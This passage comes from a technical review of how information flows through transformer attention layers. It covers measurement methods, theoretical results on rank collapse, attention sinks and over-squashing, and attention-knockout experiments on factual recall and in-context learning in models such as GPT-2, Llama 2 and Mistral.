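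The threshold can also hide diffuse attention. Suppose half of a vector comes from 100 earlier tokens in equal parts. Each edge then has an importance of 0.005, and a threshold of 0.01 removes all 100 edges. The graph would show a position that received nothing from other tokens, even though half of its content came from them. A sparse graph is therefore weak evidence that information flow was narrow. Checking this would require adding up the importances before applying the threshold.

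#### Comparison with activation patching

Researchers often find such connections with activation patching, in which they replace part of a model's internal computation with the corresponding result from a contrasting text and measure how the output changes. They have to repeat this for every component or connection they want to test, whereas Information Flow Routes needs only one run of the model.

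On 50 examples, the new method took 5 seconds, while an automated patching method called ACDC took 8 minutes, nearly 100 times as long. The ACDC time comes from earlier work, so different hardware might explain part of the gap.

In these examples, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the routes largely consisted of heads that earlier patching experiments had identified. They also included several heads that were active in almost every example. These general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. Patching finds what distinguishes a text from a contrasting one, so it can miss heads that the model needs for both.

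The choice of contrast strongly affects the results. In another task, GPT-2 Small was given a sentence with the year an event started and had to complete it with a later end year. When the contrasting sentence used a start year ending in "01", the same heads were important for both sentences, because the model still had to find a larger number. With "00", the heads that compare numbers became less important. Ferrando and Voita consider this a weakness of patching. Their method can score a single sentence without a contrast, but the choice of contrast still affects its results whenever they subtract the scores for one set of sentences from those for another.

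#### Active heads and layers in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita then measured Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web text. They counted a head as active at a position if any of its edges passed the threshold of 0.01. Heads were less active in higher layers. Feed-forward blocks were also less important in higher layers, except for the last one, which was very important.

This decline is in the number of active heads, so it doesn't show that later layers gather information from fewer tokens. A late head that spreads its attention over many tokens could count as inactive because all its edges are too weak. Importance is also relative to the vector at the position, so an update of the same size counts for less if the residual stream has grown.

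Several heads were previous-token heads, which Ferrando and Voita define as giving more than half of their influence to the preceding token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these were by far the most important heads in their layers. Other important heads in the lower layers combined the fragments of a word, for example by bringing information from "R" to "alph". Both types are concentrated, but unlike many heads with concentrated attention weights, they move a substantial amount of information.

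At the first period in a text, the vector passed through most layers almost unchanged, even when the period belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Attention and feed-forward blocks had nearly zero importance there except in the first and last few layers. We would expect this from the massive activations at the first period in the same model, because ordinary updates are tiny compared with such a vector.

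Some heads mattered only for certain kinds of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on C4, a dataset of web text, and other heads specialized in code or non-English languages. A layer profile measured on web text can therefore underestimate how active a layer is on another task.

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) found a similar concentration in GPT-2 Medium with a different method, which used 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is" and compared the 50 vocabulary tokens that scored highest for each vector. Only the few heads with the largest norms had many tokens in common with the attention block's combined output. Within a head, though, the value vectors with the highest attention weights were also the most similar to the head's output. Attention weights can be a reasonable guide to which value vectors shape a head's output, even if they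 don't show how much that head contributes to the block's output.

### Contributions in later layers

Two studies that measure more than attention weights describe broader or more dispersed information flow in later layers. Neither strongly supports the claim that later decoder layers attend more broadly.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, studied BERT-base, which is an encoder, with layer-wise integrated gradients. Integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, and adds up how sensitive the output is along the path between them. For each entry d of the input, with value x(d) and baseline value b(d), the score is

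(x(d) − b(d)) × average gradient along the path

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the actual input. Suzuki and colleagues apply the method to one layer at a time, including its feed-forward block, to measure how each incoming vector affects the outgoing vectors.

Suzuki and colleagues illustrate the result with one sentence about a firm's revenue. Near the input, contributions came mostly from a token itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, more came from related phrases farther away, and from layers 9 to 11 contributions became more uniform. They interpret this as integration across the whole sentence, but they didn't quantify it. They used a larger test, on 1,700 sentences, to check whether separate scores for attention and feed-forward blocks added up to the score for the whole layer, not whether contributions spread out with depth.

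The scores also describe the contributions of the previous layer's vectors, not of the input tokens, so uniform contributions in layer 9 don't necessarily mean the input tokens contributed equally.

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach et al., 2025) describes almost the opposite trend in the attention weights of a 12-layer BERT model. In its example maps, attention was dispersed in the early layers and focused on periods and commas in the last ones. Both observations could be right if periods and commas have large weights but short value vectors, since the remaining tokens could then still contribute fairly evenly. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same sentences, and even if it held, it would apply to encoders.

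Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024), in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, studied decoder models that accept both images and text. These models turn an image into tokens (576 in LLaVA 1.5) and place them before the question. The team used gradients to draw heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer at each layer. In a few example images, the heat maps converged on the relevant region in early layers and spread out in deeper ones.

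This might sound like broader attention in later layers, but the experiments suggest that the image tokens were no longer needed. The team removed all of them from a certain layer onward and looked for the point at which this stopped reducing accuracy. In LLaVA 1.5, which has 32 layers, that point depended on the task:

- For science questions, it was layer 12.
- For questions about text in an image, it was layer 18.
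- For questions about whether an object was present, it was layer 22 or 24, as the paper gives both numbers.
- For image captions, it was around layer 30.

Accuracy on the science questions rose from 65.0% to 66.5% after the removal. Six models, including Qwen-VL and InternVL, showed similar results in most tests on four benchmarks. The small improvements may come partly from choosing the best layer on the same benchmarks. The evidence is stronger that the later layers could do without direct access to the image, probably because earlier layers had already moved the useful information to text positions.

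The heat maps may have looked dispersed because the team scaled each one by its own maximum. A map showing almost no influence anywhere could then look as bright as one showing a strong signal, so dispersed colours in a late layer might be magnified noise.

### Why a head attends where it does

ALTI, Information Flow Routes and the decompositions of Kobayashi and colleagues all take the attention weights as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to explain the weights themselves. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a vector into a small number of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a recognizable property, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

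A head's score for two positions is a product of their vectors, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a(f) × b(g) × (f · W g)

Here a(f) is the strength of feature f at the query position, b(g) is the strength of feature g at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Additional terms cover constants and whatever the features miss. The largest terms, called query-key attributions, show which properties made the head attend from one position to the other.

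Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier version of the analysis showed only that the information came from the first "Sally". Query-key attributions showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys in 3% to 10% of the model's heads made it predict generic names for an aunt instead.

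Other heads made up for part of the change. When the team kept those heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

Another example shows why knowing the source of the information isn't always enough. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it's red. In both cases, heads bring information from "banana" to the colour word, but one group of heads attends when the colour fits the banana and another attends when it doesn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

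The method explains a score but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. It can calculate attributions for every token, but finding the ones that suppress attention still takes manual inspection. This would make diffuse attention especially hard to explain, because it depends on hundreds of scores being nearly equal. The evidence also comes from a few prompts in one model.

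### One function across several heads

A single head may not be the right unit to study. In attention superposition, a model spreads one attention function over several heads, and each of those heads takes part in several functions. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence for this in *Progress on Attention*, which they describe as preliminary work at Anthropic. They trained networks with 100,000 features to imitate individual attention layers of an 18-layer model. Each feature could use any combination of the layer's heads.

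With every feature restricted to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to achieve the same accuracy. The features were also harder to interpret and connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often. A separate experiment suggested that some functions span layers, because describing the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together took about half as many active features as describing them separately.

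Superposition can cause problems for any method that scores heads individually. If twelve heads each carry a vector with an importance of 0.008 from the same token, their combined importance is 0.096. Ferrando and Voita usually removed weak connections before adding up the heads, so a threshold of 0.01 would discard all twelve. They report no significant difference in their experiments between removing weak connections before and after adding up the heads, but they didn't test specifically for superposition.

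Heads can also cancel part of each other's attention, which complicates the question of whether later layers attend broadly. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that combined heads with opposite signs. Suppose head A gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and head B gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A feature that adds A and subtracts half of B has weights of 0.5, 0 and 0. Both heads have fairly high entropy, but the feature depends only on the first token.

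## What theory predicts about attention in deep layers

In a deep transformer, "smoothing" can mean that the vectors at different positions become more alike or that a head's attention weights become more even. Most theorems describe the vectors or the combined effect of many layers, but the claim that later layers attend more broadly is about the weights in each layer. A head can spread its weight evenly over very different vectors, so one kind of smoothing doesn't imply the other.

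### From similar vectors to even weights

Similar vectors do push a head toward even weights, because the head computes its scores from them. Write the vector at position i as m + r(i), where m is the average over all positions and r(i) is what sets position i apart. If W combines the head's query and key matrices, including the division by √d, the score is

s(i, j) = mᵀWm + r(i)ᵀWm + mᵀWr(j) + r(i)ᵀWr(j)

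For a given query position i, the first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. If the vectors are nearly parallel and about equally long, the deviations r are small, and so are the last two terms. The scores are then almost equal, and so are the weights. If the scores of n tokens differ by at most g, each weight lies between e⁻ᵍ/n and eᵍ/n. With 1,000 tokens and a g of 0.1, the weights lie between 0.0009 and 0.0011, and there are at least 905 effective tokens.

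The fourth term shrinks fastest because it contains two small deviations. The third term doesn't depend on the query. As the vectors become more alike, the head's attention pattern therefore first becomes the same for every position, though it can still strongly favour certain tokens. The weights become even only once the third term is also small.

Similarity between token vectors makes attention nearly even only when the vectors are extremely similar. After normalization, a vector with 4,096 entries typically has a length of about 64. Two such vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction) still differ by a vector of length 9. Suppose the key matrix preserves that length, keys have 128 entries, and a query of length 10 points along the difference. The two attention scores then differ by about 8, which gives one token roughly 3,000 times the weight of the other.

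Rotary embeddings weaken the link further, because they let a head single out the previous token even if all the vectors are identical.

The first token is another exception. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) compares its vector with those of the next 256 tokens in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity was never above 0, whereas the similarity between ordinary tokens tends to be positive. A head can therefore put most of its weight on the first token and spread the rest almost evenly over the others. That would fit the late layers of Llama-3-8B, where Lei and Cooper found more even attention but lower entropy.

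### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks that consist only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They proved that the vectors in such a network quickly become identical. If D measures how far the vectors are from all being the same, one layer reduces it to at most

D(new) ≤ c × D(old)³

where c grows with the number of heads and the size of their matrices. With c = 1 and D = 0.5, D is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank 1. The bound guarantees it only if c × D² starts below 1, but Dong and colleagues observed it much more widely in experiments.

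The cube comes from the score formula. Positions have different attention weights only because of the fourth term, which contains two deviations. The head then applies these slightly different weights to vectors that also differ only slightly, which adds a third small factor.

In this simplified network, the third term of the score also vanishes as the vectors converge, provided the matrices and the average vector stay bounded. The theorem therefore predicts diffuse attention in late layers, but language models break its main assumptions. Dong and colleagues showed that a residual connection can preserve the differences between vectors at any depth. In the simplest case, the heads add nothing and every vector passes through unchanged. In tests on three well-known architectures, before and after training, pure attention collapsed rapidly, and residual connections did the most to prevent this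 collapse. Feed-forward blocks helped less. They slow the collapse by stretching the differences between vectors, which makes c larger.

The proof also requires every token to attend to every other, which the causal mask forbids. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, separately proved that pure attention still collapses under a causal mask, because every position can attend to the first token. However, their bound shrinks by a factor of only 1 − ε per layer, where ε is a lower limit on the weight that any visible token receives. At position 1,000, ε can't exceed 0.001, so 100 layers lower the bound by only about 10%. The vectors may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that at realistic depths.

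Sliding windows loosen the bound further because information from the first token needs several layers to reach the end of a long text. More even attention raises ε and tightens the bound, so diffuse attention would tend to speed up the collapse as well as result from it.

Wu and colleagues showed that layer normalization can keep attention from making all the vectors alike, disproving Dong and colleagues' argument that it makes no difference. The vectors can still become alike if the value matrices only rotate or reflect them, but with other value matrices they stay distinct for a broad class of inputs, however many layers follow. So once normalization is included, the theory predicts neither diffuse nor concentrated attention in late layers, even without residual connections.

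### How influence collapses onto the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* analyses what each position has received after many layers by multiplying the layers' attention matrices, as rollout does without the identity matrix. In an attention-only model with a causal mask, everything a position contains eventually comes from the first token. The argument has four steps:

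1. If the vectors and the query and key matrices stay bounded, so do the scores. Every visible token then gets at least some minimum weight ε, because the softmax never produces an exact zero.
2. The first position can attend only to itself, so it contains nothing but the first token's content at every depth.
3. Each later position takes at least ε of its new content from the first position. The largest share that any position holds from other tokens therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε or less in every layer.
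4. After L layers, that share is at most (1 − ε)ᴸ, which approaches 0 as layers are added.

With an ε of 0.02, the other tokens' share is at most 52% after 32 layers and 20% after 80.

The rollout calculations with even attention showed that this can happen without any layer giving the first token a large weight. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether attention in late layers is diffuse or concentrated.

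The paper nevertheless connects the result to attention sinks. If all positions can attend to a short prefix, the theorem predicts that influence collapses onto the whole prefix. According to the paper, this matches experiments by Gu and colleagues in which sinks formed within the prefix and not just on the first token. But a sink is a pattern in one layer's attention weights, so a theorem about the product of many layers can't explain sinks on its own.

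Position encodings can work against the drift toward the first token. Suppose each layer reduces the weight of a token by a factor of e⁻ᵐ for every step back. Distant tokens get less weight in every layer, but information from them can take many more routes through the layers. After t layers, the distance with the greatest combined influence is about

t / (eᵐ − 1)

With m = 0.1, this is 114 tokens after 12 layers and 761 after 80. The reach of the whole stack grows with depth even though every layer attends in the same way, so a longer combined reach doesn't show that later layers attend farther back.

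Small attention-only networks trained to retrieve a label from a list were more biased toward early positions when they had more layers, even though the training data had no such bias. The networks had one head per layer and the lists had only eight items, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't show how large the effect is in a language model.

### What the residual connection changes

Herasimchyk and colleagues added the residual connection to the theorem. They describe each layer as

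R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A is a matrix of attention weights, I is the identity matrix and λ is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. Ordinary rollout sets λ to 0.5 everywhere, while this version allows a different value in each layer.

If the scores and value matrices stay within certain bounds, whether influence collapses onto the first token depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, influence collapses. This happens even with a constant λ of 0.1, so a residual connection alone doesn't prevent it. If the sum stays finite, each position keeps part of its own content at any depth. For example, it keeps at least 29% when the values of λ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

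Real models have a finite number of layers, so the size of the total matters in practice. Over 32 layers, a λ of 0.05 guarantees that a position keeps at least 19% of its own content through the residual connection, but with a λ of 0.5 the guaranteed minimum is less than a billionth.

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ from the lengths of three vectors, or strictly from those of all positions taken together:

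λ = (length after + length of attention output − length before) / (2 × length after)

Suppose the residual vector has a length of 10 and the attention output a length of 2. If they point the same way, the result has a length of 12 and λ is 0.17. If they are perpendicular, λ is 0.11. If they point in opposite directions, the result has a length of 8 and λ is 0. λ is therefore lower when an update cancels part of the existing vector. For an update of fixed length, λ also falls as the residual stream grows, which might help explain why some high layers matter little in pruning experiments.

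At a finite depth, the causal mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while the residual connection and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it toward recent ones. The proof assumes that later positions never put a larger share of their attention on any given opening stretch of the text than earlier positions do. A strong sink can break this rule in a single head, but the team used averages over heads and texts, which almost always obeyed it.

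The team then compared the predictions with measurements from ten decoder models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by how sensitive the probability of the predicted next token was to small changes in that token's input vector, averaged over many texts. The distance between a predicted and a measured profile is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. These are the averages over 30 combinations of model and dataset:

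| Version of rollout | Distance from measured influence | Equivalent in a 256-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 158 tokens |
| Fixed residual share (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 153 tokens |
| Measured λ in each layer | 0.09 | 23 tokens |

The third version predicted the measured profiles much better in every case. These profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of a text than in the middle. When the team made the attention output stronger or weaker in six models, the theory correctly predicted in all 24 comparisons whether influence would move toward early or recent tokens.

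For models such as BLOOM and Falcon, which subtract a fixed penalty for distance from each score, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured λ, with no information about the words in the text. This shows that much of a token's average influence depends on its position alone. But a profile averaged over many texts can't show which token determined a particular answer.

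The cause of the U shape is less certain. The λ values come from trained models, so they may partly reflect the training data. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* found U-shaped retrieval accuracy in its small networks only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. But retrieval accuracy and sensitivity are different measures, so both results may be right.

The theory leaves out feed-forward blocks and doesn't model normalization separately. It also takes each layer's attention weights as given, so it doesn't predict whether attention in late layers is diffuse or concentrated. The theory's success shows that a model can respond to tokens throughout a text without collapsing onto the first one, even if its late layers don't attend broadly.

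### Over-squashing

A position's vector has a fixed number of entries however long the text is. As more tokens contribute to it, a change to any one of them tends to have less effect. Researchers call this loss of sensitivity over-squashing. It is worst for tokens near the end of a text, which have fewer routes to the last position than early tokens do.

For example, suppose a 1,000-token text ends with the same token twice, and a head attends evenly to every token up to and including the current one. The head's average at position 1,000 includes one more copy of the repeated token than its average at position 999, so the two differ by only a thousandth of the gap between that token's vector and the average at position 999. In a long enough text, the two positions become almost indistinguishable to the model.

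In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on how strongly a small change at one input token can affect a later position after L layers:

sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (product of the weights along a route)

The sum runs over all routes between the two positions. Each step's weight is the total attention across all heads, plus a small term for staying at the same position. C reflects how much a layer can magnify a change. With a C of 1.5 and 32 layers, the factor Cᴸ is about 430,000, so the bound is far too loose to estimate a real model's sensitivity. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed, although changing a token in a real model can change where later heads attend.

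### Sinks as a brake on mixing

The bound suggests that attention sinks can limit how much a change in one token affects others. Under the causal mask, the first position can't receive anything from later tokens, so attention to it can't pass on a change in any of them. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token, only 20% is left to carry such a change. If the first token were removed and the head kept the proportions among the others, each remaining weight would become five times as large. A route with two such attention steps would become 25 times as strong. The first token's value vectors are also short, as Gu and colleagues found, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

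To test this, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a passage about Shakespeare and changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same. They measured how much this changed the vectors throughout the model, with and without the special marker at the start of the text. Without the marker, the change spread much more strongly, and attention became more even in the four heads they show.

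This is what the theory predicts, but the test used a single passage, and removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. The team also trained models with about 120 million parameters. In one trained with the marker always in first position, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, its vectors may have changed more in part because the model no longer worked properly.

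The training experiments give cleaner support. All the models saw the same total number of tokens and reached similar losses, but those trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. Sinks also formed when the training texts didn't begin with a special marker, so the first position matters more than the marker.

Barbero and colleagues argue that deeper models need more attention sinks because each additional layer mixes the tokens further. In Llama 3.1, they found that the first token received an average attention weight of at least 0.8 in 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. These models differ in their number of heads as well as in depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

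They also write that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token. That could be true, but the published count, in which 78% of heads pass the cutoff, doesn't establish it. If those heads give the first token between 0.8 and 1 of their attention, and the others give it between 0 and 0.8, the average could be anywhere from 63% to 96%.

The theory predicts concentrated attention in deep models, but not in which layers. The measurements don't settle this either. Barbero and colleagues report weaker sinks in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found sinks in almost all the middle-layer heads of Llama 3 8B. Part of the disagreement may come from different cutoffs for what counts as a sink. A head that gives the first token an average weight of 0.5 is a sink at Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' cutoff of 0.3, but not at a cutoff of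 0.8.

### Heads that attend to themselves

A head can also avoid mixing tokens if each position attends only to itself, which produces a diagonal line in the attention matrix. Súkeník and colleagues compared this pattern with sinks and asked whether diffuse attention makes vectors more alike once residual connections and normalization are included.

One theoretical analysis covers a single attention step as it changes gradually from a diagonal pattern, where each token attends only to itself, to perfectly even attention. The result depends on what the head does with the vectors it reads. In the simplest case, normalization leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged and the head adds c times what it reads. Broader attention then makes the vectors more alike if c is positive, but less alike if c is between −1 and 0, because a negative c subtracts part of what they have in common. A model could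 therefore attend broadly in late layers and still keep its vectors distinct.

The four models tested (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B) rarely seem to do this. About half the heads met the condition under which broader attention must make the vectors more alike, and only a few met the condition under which it must make them less alike. In Llama 3 8B, the value and output matrices reduced similarity, but on average the attention weights increased it by more. The increase was larger in heads with more even attention, and replacing the learned weights with perfectly even ones raised similarity considerably. The team scaled each head's contribution up to the size of the residual stream to imitate the combined effect of many heads, so the results overstate what a single head does.

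The theorem covers a single attention step and assumes that the vectors vary in the same way at every position. It predicts concentrated attention only if a model needs to keep its vectors distinct and its heads don't subtract what the tokens share. It makes no separate prediction for late layers.

Diagonal heads are less common than sinks. Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. They argue that diagonals are less common because they require larger parameters, which training usually penalizes. A sink only requires the query and key matrices to make one token stand out, while a diagonal requires them to match every token with itself and distinguish it from all the others. In an idealized case with 100 unrelated token vectors, the penalty for a diagonal is ten times as large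 as for a sink.

When the team trained single blocks on a copying task, the penalty for the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to the length of the text beyond 100 tokens, while that for the sink solution barely changed. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay can produce more sinks. However, the proof doesn't fully cover rotary embeddings, which most current models use.

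## What changes when attention is cut

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on attention in particular layers by blocking it there while the model runs. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, called attention knockout, to trace how a model recalls a fact.

### Attention knockout step by step

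1. Take a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple", and record the answer's probability.
2. Choose which position to restrict and which tokens to hide from it. For example, the last position might lose access to "Beats Music".
3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers. In every head of those layers, set the scores between the chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax.
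4. Run the model again and record the new probability.
5. Move the window to other layers and repeat.

The result is a relative change. If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the drop is 60%.

Blocking a token sets its attention weight to 0, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and the softmax divides its original share among the other tokens. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and you block the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. A knockout therefore removes one token's contribution and enlarges all the others, which matters most when the blocked token is an attention sink.

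Blocking attention in a single layer often isn't enough, because the last position can attend to the same token one layer later. Information may also have moved to a neighbouring token in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, and five in GPT-J, which has 28. Blocking attention to the relation words ("is owned by") in only one layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect.

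### How a fact reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues tested about 1,200 prompts per model, each with a subject and a relation. Blocking attention to the relation words had its greatest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject had its greatest effect in the middle to upper layers, where the probability fell by up to 60%. A separate gradient analysis showed that the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the model, roughly layer 32 in GPT-2 XL and layer 19 in GPT-J.

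This later reading depends mostly on the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, hiding that token usually cut the probability by 50% to 100%. Hiding all the other subject tokens usually did no harm as long as the last one stayed visible. By then, the last token's vector contains a good deal of information about the subject. Converting the vector for "Iron Man" into vocabulary scores gave top tokens that included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Early feed-forward blocks supply most of this information. Cancelling ten of them in a row reduced the share of related words among the top tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention blocks.

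The team also identified the vocabulary token that each attention block's output to the last position favoured most. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, that token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer. The figure fell to 30% when they blocked attention to the subject, but was still 44% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token. It was 0% when the last position could attend only to the first token of the prompt.

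The first token nevertheless affects the size of the drops. When it stayed visible, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by at most 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the relation words lowered the probability by about 20% when the first token was among the blocked tokens and by less than 5% when it wasn't. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to removing the attention sink rather than to losing information.

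Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Mamba models in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. These models carry information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention, but one token's influence on another can still be written as a matrix entry, so the team set the chosen entries to zero. They used 672 prompts that all the compared models completed correctly.

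Hiding the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability in GPT-2 and in all the Mamba models. Hiding the relation words had an effect in very early layers of GPT-2, but only in later layers of the Mamba models. Endy and colleagues also found the subject effect in three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral, so it isn't limited to older GPT models. Hiding the first token affected nearly all of these models too, most strongly in the final layers. A large effect from a late knockout can therefore come from losing the first token as an attention sink, even if the model no longer used the words.

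The early stage varies more between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks to recall at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward blocks contributed most to this recall.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain why. Blocking a connection can't add information to the model, so the change in probability after a knockout doesn't always measure how much information the connection carried.

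### Label words as gathering points

A prompt can teach a task by example, such as by showing film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" before a review that the model has to label. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that information from each example gathers at its label word in early layers, then moves from the label words to the last position in deep layers.

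They first scored each connection by multiplying attention weights by gradients:

I(i, j) = | Σ w(i, j) × ∂L/∂w(i, j) |

The sum runs over the heads in a layer, and L is the model's error on the task. Each product estimates how much removing the connection would change the error. With a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of −0.5, for instance, removing the connection would raise the error by about 0.2. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant while the weight shrinks to 0, which is only roughly true.

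In GPT-2 XL, the connections from the example texts to the label words scored high in the early layers. In the deep layers, from about the midpoint on (layers 25 to 48), the connections from the label words to the last position dominated.

To test the first half of the proposal, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four classification datasets. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the predictions considerably, while blocking it in the last five had almost no effect. Doing the same to randomly chosen other words also had little effect. In one news example, blocking the early layers changed the most probable next token from "World" to a line break, although "World" still ranked first among the possible labels.

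This is good evidence that label words gather information early. The result for the last five layers is much less informative, because it was almost certain in advance. Information that a label word takes in during the last layer can't reach the last position, and information it takes in one layer earlier can get there only through the last layer's attention.

The evidence that deep layers read the answer from the label words is mostly correlational. In those layers, attention from the last position to the label words predicted the model's choice with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a head might attend to "Positive" because earlier layers have already determined that answer. In another experiment, training multipliers for the attention to each label word raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Attention to label words can therefore change the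 answer, but the multipliers applied to all layers, so we can't tell from this experiment which layers mattered.

Wang and colleagues tested the need for broad attention more directly by processing the examples normally, then keeping only the stored vectors of the label words and of formatting such as "Review:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, and it gave the same label as it did with the full examples in 89% of cases. When random words were kept instead of the label words, accuracy was 31.5% on average and 52.3% for the best of 20 random sets. GPT-2 XL lost more accuracy than GPT-J, falling from 51.9% to 45.0%. For this kind of task, the last position can rely on a handful of tokens in every layer, provided that those tokens could first attend to the full examples.

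### Corrupting earlier tokens from a chosen layer onward

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked how far into the model the current token still depends on the earlier ones. They chose a layer k and made one of four changes, without any retraining:

- **Noise:** they replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens at layer k with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the entries of each vector. Later layers then ran as usual.
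- **Freezing:** they reused the earlier tokens' vectors from layer k in all later layers, so the current token could still read them but they underwent no further processing.
- **Swapping:** they replaced the vector of one word with that of another word from a different prompt, such as "Italy" with "France".
- **Skipping:** they removed the attention block from every layer after k and kept the feed-forward blocks.

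Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, named capitals, answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD benchmark) and summarized news articles. These models were poor at arithmetic, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave sums of single digits to Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics. The table shows where performance matched that of the unaltered model:

| Task | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
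|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Top half of the layers | Top 30% | Similar to noise |
| Arithmetic | Top half | Top 10% only | Never; accuracy at chance |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 from layer 18–20, Yi from 25, Mistral from 30 | Llama 2 from layer 25–27; Yi and Mistral never fully | Llama 2 from layer 27; the others similar to noise |
| News summaries | Llama 2 in the top 30%, Yi in the top layers; Mistral slightly worse | Llama 2 and Mistral clearly worse; conflicting accounts for Yi | Similar to noise |

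On the capitals task, the models performed almost at chance below a certain layer and recovered quickly above it. That layer ranged from 8 for Llama 2 with freezing to 25 for Yi with shuffled vectors.

When "France" replaced "Italy" in the first two thirds of the model, the answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" became "Paris". In the top third, the same swap had no effect, and the answer stayed "Rome". This agrees well with the depth at which Geva and colleagues found that the subject stopped mattering. The swap alone doesn't rule out that the country's identity had moved to another token, such as the question mark, that the last position was still attending to. The noise test makes this unlikely for the top 30% of layers, because it corrupted every earlier token and the answers stayed correct.

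Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models work in two phases, first gathering information from earlier tokens and then processing it mostly within the current token. Freezing gives only weak support for this because it still lets the current token attend to earlier tokens throughout the model, but it does show that the earlier tokens' own vectors are often ready by the middle of the model.

Noise is a harsher test than freezing. It may do more than remove information, because random vectors also destroy the unusual vector that makes the first token a sink, which freezing preserves. This could partly explain why models tolerated freezing from about halfway but tolerated noise only later.

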